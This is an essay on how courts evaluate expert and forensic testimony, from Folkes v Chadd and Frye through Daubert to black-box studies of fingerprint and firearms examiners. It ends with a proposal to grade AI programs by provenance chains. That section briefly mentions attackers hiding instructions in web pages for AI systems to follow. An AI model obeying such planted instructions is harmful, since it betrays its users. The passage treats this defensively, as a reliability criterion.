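English courts once handled specialist questions by choosing jurors who already knew the subject. In cases involving pregnancy, for example, they used juries of women experienced in childbirth, as Times Higher Education's *Silt deposits scientists in key position near bench* recounts. A judge could also take advice from experts, or the two sides could call them as witnesses. Calling experts as witnesses became the normal practice, although courts expected witnesses to report what they had seen or heard and to leave the conclusions to the jury.

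The leading case is Folkes v Chadd (1782). The harbour at Wells in Norfolk was silting up. Its commissioners blamed embankments that protected the landowners' marshes from the tide, and wanted to remove them. Both sides tried to hire the engineer John Smeaton, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *How John Smeaton helped transform expert testimony*. The landowners hired him, and he reported that the harbour was decaying mostly from natural causes. One judge rejected the report as speculation. On appeal, Lord Mansfield ruled that Smeaton could testify, because his opinion rested on undisputed facts about tides, winds and sand, and only men like him could judge what followed from them.

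But if only men like Smeaton can judge such a question, the jury cannot tell whether Smeaton is right, and his report cleared the people who were paying him. Golan shows in *The history of scientific expert testimony in the English courtroom* that scientists have contradicted each other in court for at least two centuries. In 1901 Learned Hand, later a celebrated American judge, asked how jurors could choose between two statements that each rest on experience foreign to their own. He observed that they need an expert "just because they are incompetent for such a task", in a passage reprinted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*.

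Hand wanted neutral experts to advise the jury. American courts mostly kept experts paid by the parties and relied on gatekeeping, which means deciding whether a claim's source or method is good enough before letting anyone hear or use the claim.

### Three rules and one lie detector

In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington for murdering a doctor. He had confessed, but now said he had made up the confession to get a share of the reward money. His lawyers turned to the psychologist William Moulton Marston. *On Evidence*, an article on the case, says the lawyers were Marston's students. Marston believed that lying raises a person's systolic blood pressure. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) reports that he tested Frye in jail without charging a fee and concluded that the confession "was a lie from start to finish".

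If credentials were enough, Marston would have been allowed to testify. He had a law degree and a doctorate from Harvard, but these say little about a device that he had developed himself and was eager to promote. (He later created Wonder Woman, whose lasso makes people tell the truth.)

The trial judge reportedly looked through Marston's papers for five minutes and excluded his testimony the next day, because lie detection was not yet common knowledge. The appeals court upheld the exclusion in 1923 but applied a different test, that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Physiologists and psychologists had not accepted Marston's method.

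A judge can apply this rule without understanding the method, by finding out what specialists think of it. In this case the specialists had reason to be cautious. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, who pioneered lie detectors in police work, wrote to Marston about people who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure. The drawback of the rule is that it keeps a sound new method out of court until specialists accept it.

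The judge also has to decide which people make up the field. Professional polygraph examiners are more likely than psychologists to accept the polygraph. In *United States v. Zeiger* (1972), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in the city where Frye was decided, was ready to admit polygraph results, but the appeals court reversed the decision. The law firm Bracewell's *'Williams' Tackles 'Frye' and Scientific Evidence* discusses an extreme case, *People v. Williams* (2020), from New York's highest court. Part of the DNA evidence came from a program used only by the laboratory that developed it. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting that evidence. The laboratory's acceptance of its own program gave no independent support, just as the followers' agreement gives none in Goldman's example of the guru.

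The third rule came from a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two families claimed that it had caused their children's birth defects. The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, cited more than thirty published studies that had found no such effect. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the published data. Lower courts excluded their testimony because their methods were not generally accepted. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, had replaced the Frye rule in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. The Court suggested factors to consider but made none decisive.

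| Daubert factor | What it is evidence of | Marston's test in 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method, and has | That the method had a chance to fail | Marston had tried it in military and civilian settings |
| Peer review and publication | That other specialists had a chance to find mistakes | Frye's lawyers gave the judge Marston's dissertation and other papers |
| Known or potential error rate | How often the method gives a wrong answer | Unknown for murder suspects, and Larson had records of liars it would miss |
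| Standards for carrying it out | That different examiners would get the same result | Marston wanted only psychologists with legal training to interpret the readings |
| General acceptance | That people able to judge the method are willing to rely on it | Lacking among physiologists and psychologists |

The error rate is the most useful of these to a jury, because it measures how often the method is wrong. But it has to come from tests with known answers, and a court that relies on them can repeat Croesus' mistake of testing one ability and relying on another. An examiner can easily find out how often a lie detector catches students who lie about a playing card, but that rate may not hold for a man facing hanging, who is frightened whether or not he is lying. Frye's case can't serve as a test because, although his alibi failed, nobody ever proved whether his confession was true.

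Peer review is weaker evidence than it sounds, since reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the experiment.

A judge applying Daubert would probably have excluded Marston too. *Frye's Backstory* finds that courts have been no more willing to admit lie detector evidence under the newer standard than under the old one. In 2014, 29 states excluded polygraph results under all circumstances, 15 admitted them if both sides had agreed beforehand, and only New Mexico admitted them routinely.

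Rehnquist (1993), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, agreed that the Frye rule was gone but worried that judges would now have to become "amateur scientists". When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses", but they still excluded the families' experts. One reason was that none of the experts had studied whether Bendectin caused these defects before being hired to testify about it. A judge can weigh that fact about the witnesses' interests without knowing any chemistry.

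### How far the judge's review goes

The Supreme Court had said in Daubert that judges should examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone, but that proved hard to do. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he repaired. His experts cited a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different kind of cancer, and four studies of people, none of which clearly supported their opinion. The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court agreed that a judge may do this when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

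Justice Stevens objected that the judge had gone through the studies one at a time, while the experts had relied on all of them together. He had a point, because if four studies each double the odds that a chemical causes cancer, and their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by sixteen. A judge who rejects each study as too weak will miss their combined strength. But the experts still had to show that each study favoured their conclusion at all, and it isn't clear that the mouse research did.

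The Court also held in Joiner that an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's decision about an expert only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same method, and appeals courts can uphold both.

Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's screening duty to experts who rely on skill and experience. A minivan's tyre had blown out, and a passenger had died in the crash. An engineer testified that he could tell by sight and touch whether an owner had misused a tyre. He looked for four signs of misuse, and if he found fewer than two he blamed a defect. This tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. The engineer had seen some trace of all four signs, but judged most of them too slight to count. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. It said that experts must be as rigorous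 in court as in their ordinary work, and that judges could choose which Daubert factors suited the case.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains most of this. As amended in December 2023, it lets a witness with expert knowledge, skill, experience, training or education give an opinion if the side calling the witness shows the judge that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting without one, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
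- (b) the testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

A 2023 amendment added the phrase "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The committee that drafted it complained that many judges had been admitting testimony that lacked sufficient facts or data, or that did not reliably apply the expert's methods to the case, and leaving the jury to weigh those flaws. A proposed Rule 707 would apply similar conditions to some AI output.

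### Brewer's argument

All of this assumes that a judge can tell a reliable method from an unreliable one. Scott Brewer, a legal philosopher at Harvard, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1998 that judges and jurors without scientific training often cannot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A court that takes away someone's liberty or property must have good reasons for what it decides. Brewer calls this "intellectual due process".
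2. When experts disagree on a point that decides the case, the court has to accept one of them over the other.
3. A person without the training can choose by the content of the testimony, by general rules of reasoning, by the experts' demeanour or by their credentials.
4. Judging the content takes the very training that this person lacks.
5. General rules of reasoning will expose a contradiction, but two competent experts can both be consistent.
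6. Demeanour shows who is a practised witness.
7. Both experts usually have good credentials, and ranking them takes knowledge of the field.
8. So the choice is arbitrary, even when it turns out to be correct.

Brewer concluded that whoever decides such a case should have both legal authority and scientific training. That would help in a specialised court, but in a general court, a judge who trained as a chemist will be a novice when a case depends on brain scans.

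The third premise is the easiest to attack, because it leaves out track records, the evidence Goldman was most hopeful about. A juror who learns that one method was wrong in 5% of cases where the answer was known, and another in 40%, has a good reason to prefer the first. But nobody can test the experts in a case like Joiner's on a hundred past lung cancers whose causes are certain, so Brewer's conclusion holds for many of the disputes where experts are needed most.

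### Questioning the experts

Lawyers traditionally answer that cross-examination will expose a bad expert. After an expert testifies, the other side's lawyer, usually with help from their own expert, might ask how much the witness is earning, whether the witness said the opposite in an earlier case, or why the report leaves out the largest study.

Cross-examination is good at exposing an expert's bias and inconsistency, because jurors can follow questions about them, but it is much worse at exposing technical mistakes. The lawyer is trying to win, and an honest expert who admits some doubt may look worse than a confident one who doesn't. Jurors who can't follow the evidence tend to rely on which witness seems more credible, an approach Saks (2023) calls "more of an illusion than a solution".

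Australian courts often question opposing experts together, a procedure known as concurrent evidence or, informally, hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report that sets out what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the trial they sit side by side while the judge takes them through the disputed points. Each expert explains their own position, comments on the other's and may question the other directly. The lawyers can then ask their own questions.

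An expert will catch an evasive answer that a lawyer would miss, and may hesitate to exaggerate in front of a colleague who knows better. Discussion between experts can also reduce a technical dispute to a question a judge can assess. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a new wall caused a flood. If the discussion shows that one assumed the river was at its normal level and the other assumed its level after a week of rain, the judge can check the weather records for the days before the flood.

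Sennacherib kept his diviners apart so that they could not coordinate their answers. The Australian procedure brings experts together, which makes sense because different sides are paying them. An expert's concession that hurts the client is better evidence than the same statement from the client's opponent. But agreement reached in a private meeting may only mean that the junior expert gave way to the senior one. And if both experts learned the same mistake as students, neither will correct it.

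### Neutral experts and the view of the field

Hand's idea of neutral experts survives in Rule 706, which lets federal judges appoint their own experts. They seldom do. In a survey from the early 1990s, only about one judge in five had ever appointed one. In the best-known example, a few years later, a judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. In 1998 they reported that the evidence did not show that the implants caused the diseases of the immune system and connective tissue that many of the women had blamed on them.

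A neutral expert has no client to please, but may still share the biases of the profession. The judge also needs advice on whom to choose. Still, finding a respected epidemiologist is easier than deciding which of two epidemiologists is right.

In 2022, Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposed a more radical change, which he calls the consensus rule. In a case about whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, jurors would decide what the relevant scientific community believes and adopt that belief, instead of deciding the question themselves. Under Frye, jurors who hear from two experts with accepted methods must still choose between their conclusions. Under Cheng's rule, they would need to know only what most specialists think, which they could learn from surveys, review articles and the statements of professional bodies.

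The consensus rule can mislead a court when the specialists are wrong. Imagine that in 1985 a worker with a stomach ulcer sues her employer, blaming the stress of her job. Most doctors at the time thought that stress and excess acid caused ulcers. The employer calls Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor who has published evidence that a bacterium is responsible and has swallowed it himself to prove that it inflames the stomach. Under the consensus rule the jurors must disregard him, even though he would go on to share a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

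Under Daubert a judge could have let Marshall testify, because others could test his claim and a journal had published it. But jurors who are free to believe Marshall can also believe a lone doctor with a published paper and a bad theory, and such doctors far outnumber those like Marshall. Cheng can accept getting the ulcer case wrong if specialists as a group are right more often than jurors who pick between two witnesses, which is probably true in most of medicine.

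Consensus in a field does not show that its methods work if the field has never checked them against known answers. Sennacherib's diviners could have agreed on how to read sheep's livers. The Supreme Court noted in Kumho Tire that general acceptance does not help when the discipline is astrology or necromancy. Someone therefore has to decide which fields deserve deference, and Cheng's rule leaves that decision to people outside those fields.

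### A manual for judges

The remaining reply to Brewer is to teach judges some science. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, has published the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* since 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition came out in December 2025 with new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026). Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she used the manual to supplement, and sometimes replace, what the lawyers told her. The manual can therefore have a lot of influence on a judge, even though nobody can cross-examine its authors.

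Environmental law expert Jessica Wentz and climate scientist Radley Horton, both of Columbia University, wrote the climate chapter. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw it. They called it advocacy and complained that Wentz and Horton had not consulted anyone who disagreed with them. Cities and states were suing oil companies over climate change at the time, and the chapter covered how scientists trace harm to particular sources. On 6 February the Center's director replied in one sentence that the Center had omitted the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026).

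Wentz and Horton (2026) answered the complaint in *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”*, and pointed out elsewhere that scientists and judges had reviewed the chapter before publication. *‘Political Attack’*, a news report, describes an open letter in which 28 of the manual's other authors protested that judges would now have to rely more on paid witnesses. In July President Trump ordered officials to look into the National Academies' federal funding, according to Clark (2026) in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The academies had kept the chapter on their website, but on 7 August they took it down pending an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) states that the review is about how the chapter was produced and "not about the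 validity of climate science".

Neither removal is evidence that the chapter was wrong. The Center gave no reason, and the Academies acted under a threat to their funding. Better evidence about the process appeared on 30 September, when Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published emails from the drafting. Pielke had criticised the chapter before, but his *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (2026) quotes the emails at length. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger, who directs the Columbia centre where Wentz and Horton work and also belongs to a law firm that represents cities and counties suing oil companies. In March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual decided that, because of those lawsuits, he should not be an author. Burger agreed but kept helping with the draft, in his words, "behind the scenes".

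Pielke also found that over 40% of the text in the sections on extreme weather came from a 2020 article that Burger had led. Wentz and Horton were co-authors of that article and a footnote acknowledged it, so the overlap is less damning than it sounds. Burger's continued part in the drafting is more serious, because the committee had decided that his interest in the lawsuits mattered, and a judge reading the chapter could not have known that he was still involved. Hadith critics worried about tadlis because a reader cannot allow for the bias of someone whose name is missing. They also knew that a missing name does not make a report false. The emails give judges a reason to have other climate scientists check the chapter line by line, a check that the Academies' review of procedures was not set up to do.

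## How well courts tell sound experts from unsound ones

Judges need a science manual because few have scientific training. In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges, chosen to represent judges across the United States. Most supported their role as gatekeepers, but only about one in twenty could clearly explain falsifiability, the idea that evidence must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. About as few could explain an error rate. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance.

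In 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges could recognise a bad study. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a harassment lawsuit in which an expert wanted to testify about an experiment. In some versions the experiment was sound, and in others it had a serious flaw, such as having no control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the testimony when the experiment was flawed as when it was sound. In a real case, though, the other side's lawyer might have pointed out the flaw.

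### Did Daubert change what judges do?

If judges don't understand the Daubert factors, telling them to apply the factors may not help much. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill compared published court opinions from before and after Daubert. According to *The Gatekeeper’s Toolbox*, an article on how judges handle challenges to experts, they found that the chance of an expert's reliability becoming an issue rose from 68–71% in the four years before Daubert to 76–89% in the four years after, and that judges found experts unreliable more often. But *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup and colleagues, 2002) looked at appeals in criminal cases and found no change in how often courts admitted experts.

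In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) compared how often defendants in different states moved cases to federal court. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often do this, and Daubert applies in federal court. If Daubert is much harder on plaintiffs' experts, defendants should move cases more often from states that still use the Frye rule. Their analysis indicated that a state's choice of rule made no difference in injury lawsuits. Other researchers have since analysed the same kind of data and concluded that adopting Daubert did change how often defendants moved cases. Daubert may also have made judges everywhere more suspicious of bad science, including those who still applied Frye, and a comparison between states would miss that.

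All this research measures how strict judges are, or how strict lawyers expect them to be. It can't show whether judges exclude the unsound experts, because nobody has a list of which experts were right. A judge who excluded half of all experts at random would look very strict. *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, a study of a large set of state lawsuits, notes that there was little evidence that Daubert affected the quality of expert testimony.

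### What jurors notice

Jurors also miss flaws, especially the less obvious ones. In a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Núñez, 248 people eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial in which an expert described a study of how suggestible witnesses are. They thought less of the study when it had no control group, but not when something else could have caused the results or when the researcher running it could have influenced the participants.

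The Supreme Court said in Daubert that cross-examination and opposing evidence were the proper ways to attack shaky testimony. These methods work well only if they make jurors trust flawed studies less without reducing their trust in sound ones. Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of the first expert whether or not that expert's study was flawed, even when the opposing expert discussed the flaw.

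Cross-examination has a mixed record. Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020), in *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, found that it did not appear to affect how mock jurors saw a firearms examiner's testimony, or their verdicts. Jacqueline Austin and Kovera (2015) found that a cross-examination explaining what a control group is for helped jurors notice when one was missing. So Brewer was probably too pessimistic in claiming that untrained people cannot judge the content of expert testimony. But a lawyer has no reason to explain this unless it helps the client. Participants in experiments like these also usually read a summary and decide alone, so real jurors, who deliberate, may do better or worse.

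### Hair comparison and the reports of 2009 and 2016

For most of the twentieth century, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hair under a microscope and told juries whether they matched. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of this testimony, conducted with the Justice Department and two groups that represent defendants' interests. Examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution. Some had said that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else, or had made up odds. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. Examiners had made invalid statements in 33 of those cases, and nine of those 33 defendants had already been executed.

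The reviewers checked whether examiners had overstated their evidence, but not whether the hairs really matched. An earlier FBI study, published in 2002, came closer to answering that. DNA tests of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated under the microscope showed that in 9 pairs the hairs came from different people. Even an honest examiner could not have told juries about that error rate until someone had measured it.

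The problem extended beyond hair comparison. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists who advised the White House, reviewed seven types of evidence. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) reports that DNA from one person, DNA mixtures from up to three people, and fingerprints passed the review, while bite marks, firearms, footwear and hair did not. Fingerprints passed on the basis of only two studies, one of which had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal.

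Courts had accepted many of these methods for decades, partly because examiners rarely learned when they were wrong. A doctor who misses a cancer may see the patient again, but an examiner who wrongly matches a bullet will probably hear only that the jury convicted the defendant. The examiner may take the conviction as confirmation, although the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's testimony.

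Judges also relied on other judges. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a study of more than a century of rulings, finds that judges were sceptical at first and thought jurors could compare bullets themselves. They then accepted experts who made bolder claims, and the practice spread across the country. Rulings that simply follow an earlier one are not independent judgments of the method. As with the polygraph, the people who accepted a method were often those who made a living from it.

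In a law journal article, Gutierrez counts at least seven men whom police wrongly arrested or courts wrongly convicted after firearms examiners made mistaken identifications.

### Testing fingerprint examiners

As a remedy, the president's advisers recommended black-box studies, which test a whole profession on questions whose answers the researchers know. Researchers give examiners pairs of samples and ask whether each pair has the same source, but ignore how the examiners reach their answers.

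Police had used fingerprints for more than a century before anyone ran a large test of this kind. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the task hard, the researchers chose the non-matching pairs by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, or about 0.1%. They missed real matches much more often, in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person.

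The first figure, 0.1%, is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly called a match. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US government, misreads it as meaning that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs really match.

In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners correctly identified 62.6% of matching pairs and wrongly identified 0.2% of non-matching pairs as matches. If examiners with these rates compared 1,000 pairs, of which only 10 matched, they would correctly identify about six and wrongly identify about two, so roughly a quarter of their declared matches would be false. Non-matching pairs in ordinary casework may be easier to tell apart than those in the study, which would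 lower that share.

An average can also hide large differences between examiners. In the 2025 study, one participant made most of the false matches. A juror wants to know about the examiner who is testifying, who may be much better or worse than average. Error rates also depend on how difficult the comparisons are, and Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite studies with false match rates of 15.9% and 18.1%.

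#### Asking a second examiner

No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught all six errors. But the second examiner often knows what the first one decided. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two others at the FBI agreed. Spanish police then matched it to somebody else.

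In Rhode Island in 2024, three examiners declared a match between items whose basic features showed they could not have come from the same gun. According to Scientific American, the later examiners knew the first one's conclusion, and one of them examined the items twice and missed the differences both times. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a study of European casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's answer. The study shows that knowing the first answer sways the second examiner, but not which examiner was right, because nobody knew the true source.

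### Is "inconclusive" a mistake?

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They may declare a match (an identification), rule one out (an elimination) or call the marks inconclusive. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 volunteers on 8,640 comparisons, using guns and ammunition chosen to make the task difficult. The researchers work for the FBI's laboratory, which began studying such methods to strengthen their admissibility in court, but they published the full counts, so others can calculate the error rate differently.

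The examiners compared 2,842 pairs of bullets fired from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 20, correctly ruled out a match in 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive. They also compared 1,405 pairs in which both bullets came from the same gun. They correctly declared a match in 1,076, wrongly ruled out a match in 41 and called 288 inconclusive.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Error rate for bullets from different guns | Error rate for bullets from the same gun |
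|---|---|---|
| Count it as correct | 20 of 2,842, or 0.7% | 41 of 1,405, or 2.9% |
| Leave it out | 20 of 981, or 2.0% | 41 of 1,117, or 3.7% |
| Count it as wrong | 1,881 of 2,842, or 66% | 329 of 1,405, or 23% |

The same answers can therefore support an error rate of less than 1% or of about two thirds. How inconclusive answers are counted matters less when examiners seldom give them. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) removed the inconclusive answers from a study of handwriting experts, and the false match rate rose only from 3.1% to 3.6%.

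Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer can't be an error because it makes no claim about where the bullet came from. Some bullets are too damaged to compare, and an examiner who says so is being honest. If researchers counted every inconclusive answer as wrong, they would reward guessing.

Critics reply that examiners can answer "inconclusive" to avoid being caught in an error. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026) that she would not give a student credit for that answer in an exam. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an imaginary method that always answers "inconclusive". Such a method is useless, but its error rate is zero because it never declares a false match or rules out a real one.

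Swofford and colleagues propose a better solution, which is to report how often examiners gave each answer for each kind of pair instead of a single error rate. A court can then use a likelihood ratio to work out how strong the evidence from an answer is, as with the witnesses in Bayes' rule. Examiners declared a match for 77% of pairs from the same gun and 0.7% of pairs from different guns, so a declared match was about 109 times as likely if the gun was the same. They answered "inconclusive" for 20% of pairs from the same gun and 65% of pairs from different guns, so this answer was about three times as likely if the guns were different.

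In this study, an inconclusive answer was weak evidence that the bullet came from another gun. An innocent defendant may lose the benefit of that evidence if the jury hears only that the examiner couldn't tell. Andrew Smith and Gary Wells reached a similar conclusion about cartridge cases from a study of 228 examiners, according to Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*. But the ratio of three would change with other guns, and some of the volunteers' laboratories did not let them rule out a match from microscopic marks alone.

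Inconclusive answers are only one of the problems. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), Cuellar, Rosenblum and colleagues examined 28 studies and judged the flaws serious enough to make the studies invalid. *Towards cumulative forensic science* (2026), a commentary on their paper, treats any one flaw as less serious because a later study can avoid it, but agrees that the research as a whole has not avoided these flaws.

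### When examiners know it is a test

Everyone in these firearms studies knew they were taking part in research, and most of the examiners were volunteers. Of the 256 who first expressed interest in the study by Monson and colleagues, 173 took part. Careless or overworked examiners may have stayed away, and those who took part may have tried harder than usual. Monson and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that volunteers perform better. They also argue that the lack of a second examiner to catch mistakes should offset any extra care, but this is a guess, because the size of both effects is unknown.

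Knowing about a test can also make people do worse. Firearms examiners regularly take commercial proficiency tests and usually make errors 1% of the time or less. The president of the main supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. But in one 2023 test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was easy to rule out. On the other three, examiners declared false matches in 161 of 840 answers, or 19%. Without the inconclusive answers, the rate is 161 of 433, or 37%.

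Some of those examiners had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Another thought that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers. Scurich and Albright point out that examiners may expect a match even more strongly in casework, where a request may say "Please match these bullets to this gun". The result shows that experienced examiners can make many mistakes when they expect a match. It does not give the error rate in real cases, because nobody has shown that the test was as difficult as casework.

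The best way to avoid these problems is blind proficiency testing, slipping made-up cases into an examiner's ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center began testing its firearms examiners this way in December 2015. Staff fired guns, packaged the bullets and cartridge cases like police evidence, and marked some of them with invisible ink so they could later tell which gun each came from. Examiners who spotted a test won a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test paid the director a dollar. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the case.

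*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the first 51 cases. The examiners made no false matches and never wrongly ruled out a real one. But they gave inconclusive answers for 74% of the pairs from different guns and 31% of the pairs from the same gun.

This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. That limit is about 2% for the 143 comparisons of items from different guns, and about 8% for the only 37 of them that ended in a definite answer. Two examiners had to agree on each answer, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure rather than one person's skill.

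In 2025 Scurich, Albright and several of the Houston staff compared examiners' answers on tests they had recognized as tests with their answers on tests they had not. According to Undark, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. If this holds generally, examiners in black-box studies avoid some of the decisions they would make in real cases, and the published error rates may be too low. One critic concluded that no black-box study so far is valid.

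That conclusion is too strong for a comparison involving eleven examiners, only three of whom spotted tests of each kind. The samples they spotted may also have been unusually hard to judge. Other researchers have disputed the analysis, and by March 2026 the journal that published it had opened an investigation.

Blind tests can also reveal failures that have little to do with the examiner's judgement. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a study in which examiners had to search a database for matches to test fingerprints. They made no false matches, and they missed only two matches when the computer listed the right person as a candidate. But they reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the right person was in the database. In nearly all of these cases the computer had not listed that person, a problem that a study using ready-made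 pairs of prints could not have found.

Judges have reached different conclusions about firearms examiners' testimony. In *State v. Adams* (2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed a man's convictions after he challenged an examiner's claim that cartridge cases from a shooting came from a gun in his home. Other judges still follow precedent and let examiners testify. Better estimates of examiners' error rates may be slow to arrive. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for this kind of research in 2024.

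## Source records and rules of evidence for AI output

Engineers can test a computer program on cases with known answers, as Houston's laboratory tested its firearms examiners, but at much lower cost. However, an answer from an AI system may have passed through several programs, and a fault in any of them can make it wrong. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) borrows the hadith critics' solution of recording every transmitter of a claim and grading each one's reliability.

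Raja imagines a reference work that AI programs write and update. A scraping program extracts text from a source, a language model turns the text into an article, and another model draws on several articles to answer a user's question. The user can learn from the citations which documents the answer is based on, but not which program might have dropped a minus sign.

### A registry of programs

Each claim in Raja's system has an isnad, which in this system is a list of the source and every program that handled the claim, with version numbers. A separate registry grades these transmitters as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. It includes an error rate only if someone has measured one, because Raja thinks people would trust an invented figure too much.

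Grades apply to one subject at a time, so a model can be reliable on mechanics and weak on optics. Hadith critics likewise graded some narrators separately for the different teachers they reported from. A new version of a model starts without a grade. This guards against unnoticed decline, except when a company changes a model without changing its version number. Raja therefore wants regular retesting of any model that an outside company runs.

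The critics' two requirements for transmitters also have counterparts in AI. Accuracy corresponds to a measured error rate, and uprightness to resistance to manipulation, such as not following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Raja admits that programs have no character to judge. The distinction is still useful, because a program that rarely makes mistakes may be easy to hijack, just as al-Shadhakuni had an excellent memory but still altered hadith.

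A chain gets the grade of its worst transmitter, or at most "weak" if its record has a gap. This rule is simple but too generous to long chains. By Hooper's first formula, a chain of five programs that each damage 2% of claims delivers about 90% of them undamaged, yet it gets the same grade as a single such program. Raja mentions this problem only for a program that appears twice in one chain.

Raja adjusts the rule for language models. Extracting text or cutting it into pieces can only lose or damage information, and no later step can be relied on to restore it. A model that writes new text might repair a garbled formula, or it might replace a correct statement with a false one it learned in training. Raja lets such a model raise a claim's grade only if separate chains support the repair, and never above the model's own grade. The model can lower the grade without such support.

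In practice the two kinds of step are harder to separate. Raja counts summarising as a step that only loses information, but language models often write the summaries and sometimes add things. The difference between authenticity and truth also matters for repairs. If a model silently corrects a misprint in a textbook, the claim becomes true but no longer matches the textbook.

The grade of a claim with a poor chain can rise if a separate chain delivers the same claim and at least one of the chains meets a minimum standard. Raja's program does not count chains that share a transmitter, a family of models or an original source, much as historians distrust isnads that meet in a common link. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, which this check would not detect.

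The system judges the matn (content) separately, by looking for contradictions with what the reference work already contains. The checker can also answer that it cannot tell. The chain's grade and the checker's verdict together decide what happens to the claim:

| Chain | Content fits | Content contradicts | Checker cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all transmitters reliable | Use it | Send it to a human reviewer | Use it with a warning |
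| Complete, but a transmitter is middling or ungraded | Use it with a warning and look for corroboration | Hold it for review | Hold it for review |
| Weak transmitter or a gap | Hold it and look for corroboration | Quarantine it | Hold it for review |
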